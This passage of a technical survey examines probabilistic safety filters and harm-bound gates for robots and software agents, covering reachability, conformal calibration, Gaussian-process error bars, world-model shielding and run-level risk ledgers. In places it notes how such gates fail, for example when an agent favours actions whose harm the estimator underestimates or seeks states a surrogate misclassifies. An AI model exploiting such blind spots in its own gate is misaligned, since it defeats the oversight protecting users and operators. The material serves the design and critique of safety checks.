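The designer can lower α by choosing a larger set. Suppose the loss of braking exceeds 1 m/s² with probability 0.001 per step and exceeds 4 m/s² with probability 0.00001. Over 100 steps, a gate that reserves 12.5 m for stopping from 10 m/s covers losses up to 1 m/s² and has a harm bound of 0.1, while a gate that reserves 50 m covers losses up to 4 m/s² and has a bound of 0.001.

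### Where the disturbance set comes from

Some disturbance sets come from physical limits, such as the greatest turning rate of another vehicle, but most come from data. If a designer fixes a set in advance and all of 2,995 independent past disturbances fall inside it, then α, the chance that a new disturbance falls outside the set, is at most 0.001 with 95% confidence. Showing that α is at most 0.00002 with the same confidence takes about 150,000 disturbances. The 5% chance that the bound on α is wrong must then be added to Tα. If the designer instead fits the set to the same data, the calculation must also account for that fitting.

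Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, use the samples without first building a disturbance set. They assume the designer knows the function f but not the probabilities of the disturbances, and they search for a barrier function b that is zero or negative outside the safe region. They also require b at the next state to be at least a fixed positive fraction of b at the current state. If b is positive now, it will therefore be positive at the next step, so the system cannot leave the safe region.

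There may be no usable function that meets this condition for every possible disturbance, so Wu and colleagues require it only for the sampled ones. They then use statistical learning theory to bound the probability that a new disturbance violates the condition. This takes more samples when the search has more freedom in choosing b, because a flexible function can fit the sampled disturbances and fail on others.

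Disturbances can also change during operation. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) updates the limit as the system runs, to avoid the conservatism of a single large constant limit. The updated limit is meant to be correct at least a fraction 1 − α of the time, averaged over the long run. This is weaker than the condition behind Tα, because a limit that is wrong at each of the first 100 steps can still meet that long-run average.

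Some disturbances have no maximum size. A normal distribution, for example, gives gusts of every size some probability. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that a system exposed to unbounded disturbances eventually leaves any bounded region, so a useful guarantee must be limited to a finite number of steps. According to *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026), a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from at least one starting state if and only if the safe region contains a set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Finding such a set requires knowing which disturbances are possible but not how probable they are.

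### When the controller doesn't know the state

The game assumes that the controller knows the exact state, but a robot has to estimate its position from noisy sensors. Paudel and Borquez therefore include the uncertainty of the estimate in the state. They let the opponent choose surprising measurements as well as physical disturbances, up to κ standard deviations, and enlarge the failure set by κ standard deviations of the position error.

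They tested this in a simulated chase where an evader has to avoid a pursuer that plays the worst-case strategy. Each filter had 7,500 runs at each of three levels of initial uncertainty:

| Filter | Collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 25.4% to 31.4% |
| Ordinary reachability, estimate treated as exact | 24.3% to 30.4% |
| Ordinary reachability with a constant safety margin | 4.1% to 10.7% |
| Reachability with uncertainty in the state | 0.1% to 2.5% |

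The ordinary filter was almost useless because the pursuer was already too close by the time the estimated position reached the edge of the tube. The new filter intervened in at least 91% of runs, and its tube covered on average 13.6 to 37 times the area of the ordinary one. Paudel and Borquez attribute this caution to the worst-case treatment of measurements and to the sensor noise, which they deliberately made large.

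They also prove that if the position errors follow a normal distribution with the spread the estimator reports, then with κ = 3 and two position coordinates, the probability of a collision at any given instant is at most 1.1%. The theorem does not cover a whole run, and adding 1.1% for each of 100 instants gives a useless bound of 110%. The 2.5% of runs that ended in a collision therefore do not contradict the theorem.

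### Grids and neural networks

The classical method stores V on a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, a car described by two position coordinates and a heading needs a million grid points. A system with six variables needs a trillion. Paudel and Borquez's model of a quadrotor (a small drone with four propellers) has nine variables and needs 10¹⁸.

For such problems, DeepReach trains a neural network to give V for any state and time. Training picks random states and times and reduces how much the network's output violates the equation there. On one slice of the chase problem, where a grid calculation was still possible, the learned and exact tubes overlapped by 92% to 95% (shared area divided by combined area).

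Even with 95% overlap, some states are safe under one method but not the other. If the network assigns a positive V to a state inside the true tube, the gate may let the system enter that state, and the Tα argument no longer holds. Training reduces the average violation at the sampled points but does not bound the largest error, so the designer has to check the learned function separately, for instance with sampled runs.

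Reinforcement learning can also produce an approximate V, as *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explains. To make the learning converge, researchers introduce a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ · min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(next state) }

This brings back the problem of delayed harm. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure, where it is −1. At k steps before the failure, the equation gives V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ at 0.99, V is positive whenever the failure is 69 or more steps away, so a filter with its threshold at zero would classify the state as safe even though failure is unavoidable. With γ at 0.9999, this error occurs only when the failure is 6,932 or more steps away.

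### A distribution over the worst violation

All the calculations so far assume that the designer knows the function f. In *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022) learned f from data with an ensemble of five networks. Their program picks one network at random for each predicted step, so repeated simulations from the same state end differently. Their method therefore represents the worst violation ahead as a normal distribution with a learned mean and standard deviation, rather than as the single number that ordinary reachability gives.

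The agent may take an action only if the mean plus z standard deviations is within the safe range. Setting z to 1, 2 or 3 covers 84.1%, 97.7% or 99.9% of the distribution. If an action fails this test during training, a shield policy takes over, and its only objective is to minimise this upper value. After training, the program instead tries mixtures of the agent's action and the shield's action in steps of a tenth, and uses the acceptable one closest to the agent's.

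Yu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and flying a quadrotor in a circle between two height limits. Over five runs per task, it caused fewer violations during training than any of seven other methods, among them the conservative safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues. Its final policies almost never broke the limits, though they sometimes earned slightly less reward.

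The 97.7% figure describes the learned distribution. It applies to the real world only if that distribution covers the true worst violation, which Yu and colleagues assume but do not prove. The mean and standard deviation come from additional networks trained on the ensemble's predictions, so any error shared by the five networks also affects these estimates.

### UNISafe and unfamiliar predictions

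Later systems, called latent safety filters, apply reachability to the latent states of world models that work from camera images. A classifier trained on labelled examples supplies the margin ℓ, and reinforcement learning in runs simulated by the world model supplies V and a fallback policy. Engineers can therefore handle hazards such as a toppling tower of blocks without writing equations for them. However, every error in the world model affects the filter. In one test, researchers trained a world model on images of a small car that had never entered a forbidden zone. When they used the model to predict a drive into the zone, the simulated car jumped to a safe place.

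*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* presents UNISafe, which counts unfamiliar predictions as failures. A separate ensemble of five or ten networks predicts the next latent state, and UNISafe measures how much the networks disagree beyond the randomness each expects. If this excess disagreement exceeds a threshold, the margin becomes negative, just as it would if the robot dropped a block. The reachability calculation therefore also steers the robot away from states that would lead to unfamiliar ones.

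The threshold comes from conformal prediction on held-out runs. In a simulated task with three stacked blocks, the researchers used 100 such runs to set the threshold so that, with 95% probability, at least 95% of the steps in a new run of the same kind fall below it. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how many dangerous, unfamiliar steps also fall below the threshold. That number can be very sensitive to the threshold chosen. In a test with the small car, where the researchers could compute the true tube, the filter classified 5% of unsafe states as safe, and 56% when they raised the threshold by 0.3.

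In the block task, a robot arm has to pull out the middle block without dropping the top one. UNISafe cut failures by about half over 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe (no check for unfamiliarity) | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with plain ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

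In a test with a real robot playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 82% of replays with LatentSafe and in 8% with UNISafe, although LatentSafe had the stricter setting for V.

If even the fallback's next action is unfamiliar, UNISafe can halt the robot and call for a human. The paper provides a statistical guarantee for the threshold but no formal guarantee for the whole filter. According to the paper, a prediction can also be wrong even in a familiar situation.

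### When World Models Lie

Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share, as Berger and colleagues found for imagined runs. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, therefore measure the error itself. At every step, their program compares the latent state the world model predicted with the one it infers from the new camera image. It uses the recent distances between the two to draw a ball around the next prediction. The gate uses the lowest V it can find in the ball instead of V at the centre. If the model has been accurate, the ball is small and the filter rarely interferes.

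A rule called adaptive conformal inference sets the size of the ball. The designer chooses how often the true latent state may fall outside the ball (a miss), for example on 20% of steps. The program chooses each ball using a miss rate, which it lowers after a miss to make the next ball larger and raises after a hit to make it smaller. With the paper's settings, a miss lowers the rate by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. A cap computed from earlier runs stops the ball from growing so large that it contains latent states with no physical meaning.

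Cao and Bansal tested the new filter on a simulated car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. With UNISafe, the disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The car also hit an obstacle with the filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), which adjusts its threshold when V is inconsistent with its own later estimates. V had come from the wrong world model, so its estimates were wrong but consistent with each other. The measured prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered the car away in time.

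In a simulated task where a robot arm must not topple a vase, Cao and Bansal also disturbed the world model by changing its time scale or delaying its images. Their filter then had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. They also ran 480 tests with recorded actions on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other filters.

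Their theorem limits how often the ball misses the true latent state. Let m be the target miss rate (at most 0.5), λ the step size of the adjustment and T the number of steps. The cap is high enough that, with probability at least 1 − p, at most a share c of the steps in a new run have errors above it. Then, with probability at least 1 − p,

share of steps with a miss ≤ m + c + (1 − m + λ)/(λT)

An error outside the ball must exceed either the adaptive radius or the cap, so the bound adds a share for each. The adjustment rule keeps the radius's miss rate near m for any data, and the last term allows for a short run. The cap's share is c, but only if the new run is exchangeable with the runs used to compute the cap.

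The simulated arm experiment used m = 0.2, c = 0.1, λ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, which gives a limit of 0.3 + 17/T on the miss rate. This limit exceeds 1 for runs of 24 steps or fewer, so it rules nothing out, and it allows 47 misses in 100 steps. The Tα argument needs a miss rate closer to 0.001. Setting m to 0.001 would not be enough, because the last term alone would be 0.21 over 100 steps.

The filter could be unsafe even if the ball always contained the true latent state, because V is trained in the faulty world model and the search for V's lowest value in the ball may miss the minimum. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) reports that earlier work has shown that a latent barrier function can keep the real system safe if it has a margin proportional to the world model's error. This approach requires a limit on the error at every step, but the theorem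 limits only how often the error exceeds the ball's radius.

The filter can also break exchangeability, because its interventions produce recovery movements that may be absent from the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this and state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee. They also call it reactive, since the world model has to make a visible error before the filter becomes more conservative. On a slippery road, the error appears before the collision, but after a backup is deleted, a world model that omits the scheduled wipe may predict every step correctly until the data are gone.

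## What makes the error bar on a surrogate model a certificate?

A gate may have only milliseconds to check an action, too little time for thousands of runs of a detailed simulator. Engineers therefore train a surrogate, a fast model that approximates the slow calculation. In the server example, a simulator that replays the company's scheduled jobs might take ten minutes per command, while a neural network trained on 50,000 of its results takes a millisecond. The network's prediction can support a harm bound only if the designer also knows how far it may be from the truth.

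### Surrogate error and simulator error

The prediction can be wrong for two reasons. The network may not reproduce what the simulator would have computed, which we call surrogate error. The simulator may also differ from the real servers, for instance because its job list lacks the disk wipe, which we call simulator error. A harm bound needs a margin for each:

U(s,a) = Ĥ(s,a) + e₁(s,a) + e₂(s,a)

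The upper bound on expected harm is U = Ĥ + e₁ + e₂, where Ĥ is the surrogate's predicted harm, e₁ is the margin for surrogate error and e₂ is the margin for simulator error. If e₁ is too small with probability at most δ₁, and e₂ with probability at most δ₂, then U is valid with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, even if the two failures tend to occur together. With a prediction of 0.002, margins of 0.003 and 0.004, and a 2.5% chance of failure for each margin, the bound is 0.009 at 95% confidence, so a gate with a threshold of 0.01 would allow the action.

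An error bar describes how far the surrogate may be from whatever supplied the correct answers during calibration. If a simulator supplied them, the error bar covers only surrogate error, however rigorous the proof. A network that copies the simulator perfectly has an e₁ of zero, but if the simulator omits the wipe, the network still predicts no harm from deleting the backup. If the answers come from records of the real system, a single margin covers both surrogate error and simulator error. Such records rarely contain disasters, so most published certificates rely on simulated answers.

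### Gaussian-process error bars

Let μ(x) be a Gaussian process's prediction for an input x, here a state and an action, and σ(x) its error bar. The error bar is close to zero near inputs that the designer has already simulated and grows with distance from them. To turn it into a guarantee, the designer has to assume that the simulator's harm function f isn't too rough. A number called the RKHS norm measures roughness. It is small for functions that vary slowly and large for functions with sharp peaks. If the norm of f is at most B, and the simulator always returns the same answer for the same input, then for every x

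|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B · σ(x)

Because this holds for all inputs at once, an agent can search for the weakest point of the surrogate without invalidating the bound. If the simulator's answers contain random noise, the multiplier has to be larger. Srinivas and colleagues proved a bound for this case in 2010, and Chowdhury and Gopalan improved it in 2017. Their multiplier is

B + R · √( 2(g + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

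where R limits the noise, g is the most that the given number of observations could reveal about f, and 1 − δ is the confidence.

The bound is guaranteed only if B is at least as large as the norm of f. Suppose the prediction is 0.004, σ is 0.002 and the simulator has no noise. With B at 2, the bound is 0.008 and the gate allows the action. If the norm is actually 10, the harm could be as high as 0.024. The data can rule out any B smaller than the norm of μ, because without noise μ has the smallest norm of all functions that fit the data. But the data can't confirm that a given B is large enough, because f could have a narrow peak between two data points that raises its norm without changing the data.

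*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) states that engineers currently cannot derive B from what they typically know about a system, and cites numerical experiments in which an invalid B led to significant safety violations. *PACSBO* (2024) presents an algorithm that estimates the norm from data and treats it as local, so that the program can be less cautious where the function is smooth. Such an estimate needs a further assumption to rule out hidden peaks.

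Other bounds replace B with something easier to interpret. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) uses a limit on how fast f can change, which an engineer may know for a reactor's temperature. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) covers the case where the designer doesn't know the right settings of the Gaussian process. It assumes f is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose settings have a known prior, so the guarantee again depends on a prior.

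Even a generous limit on roughness may be false for a software agent, because one changed character in a file path can turn a harmless deletion into a disastrous one. With the usual kernels, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has no finite norm.

### Adding a quantile of past errors

A designer who can't justify a value of B can measure the surrogate's errors instead. In conformal calibration, the designer sets aside 99 cases not used in training, runs the simulator and the surrogate on each, and subtracts the surrogate's harm estimate from the simulator's. For 95% confidence, the margin e₁ is the 95th smallest of these 99 differences. As with SafeCommit's cutoff, if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, the error on the new case exceeds the margin with probability at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any surrogate and any harm function, including one with jumps.

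The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 errors, there is a 2.5% chance that the set is so unrepresentative that more than 10% of new errors exceed the margin. A designer who wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of new errors exceed the margin should set it to the second-largest error.

The margin is also the same for every case. Suppose 4% of proposals are dangerous, and the surrogate badly underestimates harm only for those. A margin that covers 95% of all proposals may then be too small for every dangerous one. Calibrating a separate margin on dangerous proposals solves this, if the designer can recognise them and has enough of them. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes a related limit in reachability analysis. A conformal set contains a new sample with the stated probability, but it may not be close to the full set of states the system can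 reach.

### Fifty-nine clean runs

When each run either fails or does not, the designer can bound the failure rate by counting failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. For p = 5% and N = 59, this is 4.8%. A system that fails more than 5% of the time is therefore unlikely to pass all 59 runs, so 59 runs without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 5%.

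Nuclear engineers have long used the same number, 59, in a safety analysis method named after the statistician Samuel Wilks. They run an accident simulation 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and take the highest temperature. They can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of all such runs would stay at or below that temperature.

If some runs fail, the designer needs more of them to support the same claim:

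| Failures observed | Runs needed for "at most 5%" | Runs needed for "at most 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The designer has to fix the number of runs and the number of permitted failures in advance. If a team tests 20 versions of a system that each fail 5% of the time, and gives each version 59 fresh runs, there is a 63% chance that at least one version passes. The claim covers only situations drawn the same way as the test cases, and if the runs are simulated, it covers only the simulator.

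### Certified sets for learned value functions

Researchers in reachability analysis use this kind of test to check learned safety values V, because a network may assign a positive V to an unsafe state. They keep only the states whose learned V exceeds some margin, draw starting states at random from this set, and simulate the fallback policy from each. A larger margin leaves a smaller and usually safer set. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) subtracts the margin from the learned function, so that zero again marks the boundary of the set. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses the same kind of correction and distinguishes the permitted share of unsafe states in the set from the confidence that the true share is no higher.

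High confidence takes relatively few runs. Showing that at most 1% of states are unsafe takes 299 clean runs at 95% confidence and 2,292 at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. Lowering the permitted share of unsafe states from 1% to 0.01% takes about a hundred times as many runs. The quality of such a certificate therefore depends mainly on that share and on how much of the state space the set covers.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) compares several methods on F1Tenth, a simulated small race car with seven state variables. The researchers simulated a million random starting states for two seconds each and certified that at most 1% of each set is unsafe, at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. They then used each learned function to filter the actions of a racing program over 100 trials, and counted how many evenly spaced gates the car passed. These are the best certified sets for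 each type of training:

| How the network learned V | Share of states certified | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|
| From the reachability equation | 51% | 132 |
| By reinforcement learning | 43% | 147 |
| From runs of a fixed backup controller | 27% | 159 |

None of the three had a collision. Progress was greatest with the network that had the smallest certified set, perhaps because that network was accurate in the states that matter for racing. In a simpler task where a grid calculation gave the true safe set, this type of network never classified an unsafe state as safe, but it had a false-unsafe rate of 37%.

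The certificate's 1% limit applies to uniformly drawn states over two seconds, not to the states that a race visits. A race is a long sequence of states determined by the racing program and the filter, and it may keep returning to states where the network is wrong. The researchers also calibrated five networks trained on the full state from the reachability equation, but one of them had large errors, and the car crashed in 6% of the races that used it.

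Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use the same 1% limit and the same confidence. Their method trains the network backwards from the final time in short stretches and freezes each stretch before starting the one before it. On a quadrotor with 13 state variables that has to avoid an obstacle, they compared it with an equation-based method, DeepReachMPC, and a method based on reinforcement learning:

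| Method | States the network classified as safe | States certified |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReachMPC | 2.1% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.7% | 0% |
| Feng and colleagues | 3.7% | 3.65% |

Without the test, the network with the worst errors would have looked the most capable. The certified share is small mainly because gravity makes failure unavoidable from most randomly chosen states. In a second task, two cars must pass each other in a narrow gap. The method certified 3.76% of all states, but 100% of the region of interest, where the cars start at low speed from opposite ends and face their goals. Neither alternative had any certified states in that region.

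These certificates cover the surrogate's error but not the simulator's, because the simulator supplies the outcomes. To prepare for simulator error, Feng and colleagues also trained a network against an adversary that makes a car drift sideways and weakens its controls. A physical car using the resulting filter completed ten laps without a collision, while the unfiltered program had three collisions in its first lap. If the laps are independent, ten without a collision show only that the collision rate is at most 26% per lap, at 95% confidence. Physical tests can supply e₂, but showing a rate of at most 1% at the same confidence would take 299 laps without a collision.

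### Sampling where it matters

Sampling at random from the whole state space puts most runs in states the system will never visit. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) certify a coarse set of states before a simulated drone race and enlarge it during the flight. When the drone leaves the certified set, the program centres a ball on the nearest point of the set's boundary and simulates runs from random states in the ball. If any run fails, it shrinks the ball to exclude that run's starting state and tries a fresh batch. It certifies the ball once a batch has no failures.

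Each batch has 158 runs, enough to support a failure rate of at most 10% at 99.9% confidence. The zero-failure calculation would require only 66, but the paper uses a simpler and more cautious formula. The repeated attempts create the same problem as testing many versions of a system. Smith and colleagues leave a certificate for the whole procedure to future work. One simple correction is to add the chances of error, so ten attempts at 0.1% each would reduce the confidence to 99%. Smith and colleagues also state that their limits apply to the distributions from which they sample, not to the states the drone meets in flight.

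Choosing test cases where the surrogate is most likely to be wrong saves more runs, but the chosen cases are no longer exchangeable with new ones. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee that holds despite this. The program starts with a random pool of states, repeatedly simulates the state with the highest estimated error, and retrains the surrogate. It stops when the estimated error is low for every remaining state. If it needed only a small part of the pool, the remaining states serve as tests that the final model has passed, so the bound on its error rate is tighter.

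The error estimates come from a conformal calibration, and the theorem adds the calibration's failure probability to the total. In the experiments, Deglurkar and colleagues reuse one calibration set in every round and argue that the resulting dependence is weak. Their theorem bounds how often the final model misclassifies a state drawn from the original distribution, so it does not cover an agent that seeks out the states the model still misclassifies.

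### Bounding a network over a whole region

Neural-network verification computes limits on a network's output that hold for every input in a region, without sampling. For example, a tiny network might take an input x between 0 and 1 and output max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5). The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the output can't exceed 1. The true maximum is 0.5, and this limit is higher because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on x. Splitting the input range into 100 equal pieces and bounding each separately lowers the limit to 0.51. With ten inputs, the same split would produce 10²⁰ pieces, so practical methods use better approximations and split only where that tightens the limit.

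The verification result applies only to the network itself. If the network wrongly predicts a harm of 0.001 for every deletion, verification will confirm that its output never exceeds 0.001. Verification therefore supplies neither e₁ nor e₂, but it can fix a weakness in other methods. For example, Cao and Bansal's filter searches a ball of latent states for the lowest V and may miss it, whereas verification would give a lower bound on V over the whole ball.

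Verification can also cover surrogate error when the correct answer solves a known equation. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) proves a bound on how much a network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation anywhere in the region of interest, not only at sampled points. From this bound it derives one set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and another guaranteed to lie inside it. The guarantee assumes that the equation describes the real system, so it does not cover simulator error.

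### From error bars to a finite model

An error bar on a surrogate model covers only one step. To bound the harm of a whole run, the designer can turn the regression into a finite model, called an interval abstraction. The designer divides the state space into cells and uses the regression and its error bars to work out where each action can lead from each cell.

Suppose a robot moves on a line that the designer has divided into cells one metre wide. From anywhere in one particular cell, a forward move ends between 4.1 and 5.3 metres with probability at least 0.99, after allowing for the regression's error. This range overlaps two cells, 4 to 5 metres and 5 to 6 metres. Each of these two cells gets a probability between 0 and 1, and all the others together get at most 0.01. Robust value iteration can then use these bounds to compute a harm bound for the whole future.

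If the only obstacle is in the cell from 7 to 8 metres, this step adds at most 0.01 to the probability of harm. If the obstacle is in the cell from 5 to 6 metres, the probability of hitting it is 1 under the worst model, even if the robot almost always stops before 5 metres. Smaller cells reduce this overestimate, but making cells a tenth as wide multiplies the number of cells by ten for each state variable.

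Reed and Lahijanian's shield uses an interval model of this kind, built by kernel regression. If the regression uses logged steps of the real system, its error bars apply to that system and there is no separate simulator error. But the roughness assumption must then hold for the real dynamics, which are harder to inspect than a simulator.

### Sampling inside a learned world model

Approximate model-based shielding checks an agent by simulating its future in a learned world model. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extended it to robots with continuous movements. At each step, the program simulates many short futures under the agent's policy and calculates the share that break a safety rule. If that share is too high, a backup policy takes over.

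The two main theorems separate sampling error from model error. The first assumes that the program can simulate the true world. To estimate the probability of a violation to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, the program needs to simulate ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) futures, which is 738 when ε and δ are both 0.05.

The second theorem uses the learned model and assumes that its one-step error is small in every state. If the program looks n steps ahead, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, must be at most ε²/(2n²). This implies a total variation distance of at most ε/(2n) per step, so by the simulation lemma the model error over n steps is at most ε/2. That leaves ε/2 for sampling error instead of ε, which quadruples the number of futures to 2,952.

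Simulating more futures reduces only the sampling error. If the program looks 20 steps ahead, every one-step prediction must still be accurate to 0.00125. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption "quite strong" and say that it may hold only after the agent has sufficiently explored the whole state space, though accuracy in the states relevant to safety may be enough. Training makes the model's error small on average over the agent's experience, but this does not guarantee a limit on the error in every state.

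The experiments used three tasks from Safety Gym and compared three versions of the shield with an agent that had the same type of world model and a penalty for violations. The shielded agents committed 41% to 63% fewer violations during training but earned less reward, and each still committed more than 9,000 violations. The experiments did not establish the limit on model error that would have made the shield's estimates certificates.

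### CURE: certify the decision or collect more data

Looking at a world model's predictions is a poor way to judge its error. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, studied world models that generate a video of what a robot's action would lead to. Their method, CURE, decides whether the model is good enough to choose an action. For each alternative action b, it computes

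certificate = predicted gain over b − (model error × support mismatch)

The program estimates the model error as a root-mean-square error on held-out clips. The support mismatch grows when the planner's choice or the alternative is rare in the training data. The program treats the decision as trustworthy if the certificate stays above a small negative tolerance for every alternative that the data cover well enough.

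Suppose the data contain two actions in some situation, the planner always chooses the rarer one, and the model error is 0.05. If the rare action makes up 10% of the data, the mismatch is √(1/0.1 + 1/0.9), or 3.3, so the predicted gain has to exceed 0.17, ignoring the tolerance. If the rare action makes up 0.5%, the predicted gain has to exceed 0.71. The required gain rises because the average error can be small even when the error on a rare action is large. For harm, a root-mean-square error of 0.005 in a given situation permits an error of 0.016 on an action that makes up 10% of the data, which is more than a gate's threshold of 0.01.

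In a simulated task where a robot pushes blocks on a table, 22% of decisions passed. Kim and colleagues measured regret, the loss compared with the best available action, on a scale where a random action scores 1. The decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, and the others 0.38. When the researchers instead trusted the 22% of decisions with the best video quality, average regret was 0.49 for those decisions and 0.26 for the rest.

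When no model passes because the data lack the relevant actions, the program carries out those actions and retrains. When there was very little relevant data to start with, adding 300 clips chosen this way reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 clips of the robot's usual behaviour reduced it only to 0.38.

CURE bounds regret rather than harm, so a certified decision may still be dangerous if every alternative is worse. Its certificate also relies on estimates of the model error and of how often each action occurs in the data. When the clips show a real robot, the certificate can cover the difference between the model and the world. But even the evaluation on real videos needed a separate model to score the actions the robot had not taken.

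Collecting the missing data is harmless when a robot pushes blocks. But a designer who needs data on deleting a backup would have to delete one, presumably in a copy of the company's systems. The new data would give the model's error on that copy, so the bound would still need a margin for the difference between the copy and the live servers.

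## How do bounds on single actions add up over a whole run?

In the exploding bandit experiment, even a gate that used the true risks could allow 25 actions with a 10% risk of explosion each, which gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The gate did not track the total risk of the actions it had already allowed.

### What the bound covers

Whether a gate has to keep such an account depends on the continuation policy used in its harm bound. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the bound covers anything the agent may do in the remaining steps. With 24 more risky actions available, the bound for the first action is 0.93, so the gate refuses it. If the gate allows an action, the expected harm from that point on is at most 0.1, because the bound already includes the harm from all later actions. Baheri and Wei's certificate works this way, limiting the risk of the entire run before it starts.

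A gate that scores only the next step would allow all 25 actions. So would a gate whose bound assumes that the fallback takes over right after the action. That bound can include delayed harm from the action at any point in the future, but it omits harm from the agent's own later actions. If the fallback is perfectly safe, each action has a bound of 0.1, and the gate accepts that risk 25 times. Both gates need a risk budget for the whole run.

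The chance that at least one bound is wrong can also grow over a run. If the designer computes a fresh 95% bound at each of 25 steps, and the bounds fail independently, there is a 72% chance that at least one is too low. Baheri and Wei's method and the Bayesian α rule avoid this because a single δ covers every step.

### A budget for the run

The simplest budget gives every action an equal share of the limit. A limit of 0.01 over 500 steps allows 0.00002 per action, and an agent that spends 499 steps reading harmless files can't put the unused shares toward one risky change.

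A harm ledger is more flexible. Zhang and colleagues describe an optional one in CASEL. It starts at zero, and whenever an action runs without a check, the program adds that action's risk score. If an action would push the total over the budget, the program has to verify it, try it in a sandbox or ask for approval. With a budget of 0.05, an agent could make 200 file reads at 0.00005 each and one configuration change at 0.03, for a total of 0.04. A second such change would bring the total to 0.07, so it would need a check.

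The proof that this works is short. Let D_t be 1 if the action at step t runs without a check and 0 otherwise, let X_t be the harm the action causes, and let r_t be the amount charged to the ledger. Suppose that, given everything known when the program decides, the expected value of X_t is at most r_t. With a budget of B,

E[ΣD_t X_t] ≤ E[ΣD_t r_t] ≤ B

The first inequality holds because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the actions depend on one another. The second holds because the program never lets the total charge exceed B. The agent may therefore react to earlier results in any way, and nobody has to know the number of steps in advance. However, the program must charge delayed harm to the action that causes it. In the backup example, that action is the deletion, even though the wipe comes 500 steps later.

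The proof requires each r_t to be a true upper bound in the situation at hand. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the program uses calibrated estimates instead. They simulated 6,000 runs of 20 actions for each of 20 random seeds. The true expected harm exceeded the estimate on 54% of the unchecked actions. Average harm from unchecked actions exceeded a budget of 0.04 by 10% and a budget of 0.08 by 2%. The overruns were small, presumably because overestimates offset most of the underestimates, but that offsetting isn't guaranteed for an agent that favors actions whose harm the estimator underestimates. The ledger also excludes harm from checked actions, which added another 0.086 per run, about half the total.

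The ledger also raised the share of simulated runs with a seriously harmful failure from 7.02% to 11.82%, with the same amount of computing used for checks. The budget is first-come, first-served, so once early actions have used it up, the program uses its checks on late actions that carry little risk. CASEL therefore leaves the ledger off by default. The simulation relies on assumptions about how well each check works, for example that human approval prevents 96% of failures, so it compares rules and does not predict real harm rates. The result is compatible with the proof, because a ledger with true bounds limits total harm but does not put the checks where they prevent the most harm.

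### Calibrating on complete runs

A designer can measure how often complete runs end in harm instead of adding up bounds on single actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) compares this approach with controlling each step separately. The paper's gate uses a judge, typically a language model, to score the risk of each proposed action, and blocks any action that scores at or above a cutoff.

Suppose that at most 5% of 20-step runs may contain a harmful action. To control each step, the designer limits the miss rate, the share of harmful proposals that the gate lets through, to 5%/20, or 0.25%. The chances of a miss at the 20 steps then add up to at most 5%. Calibrating the gate's cutoff to this miss rate takes at least 399 examples of harmful proposals. With fewer, the gate blocks everything. If at most 1% of 500-step runs may contain a harmful action, calibration takes at least 49,999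 examples.

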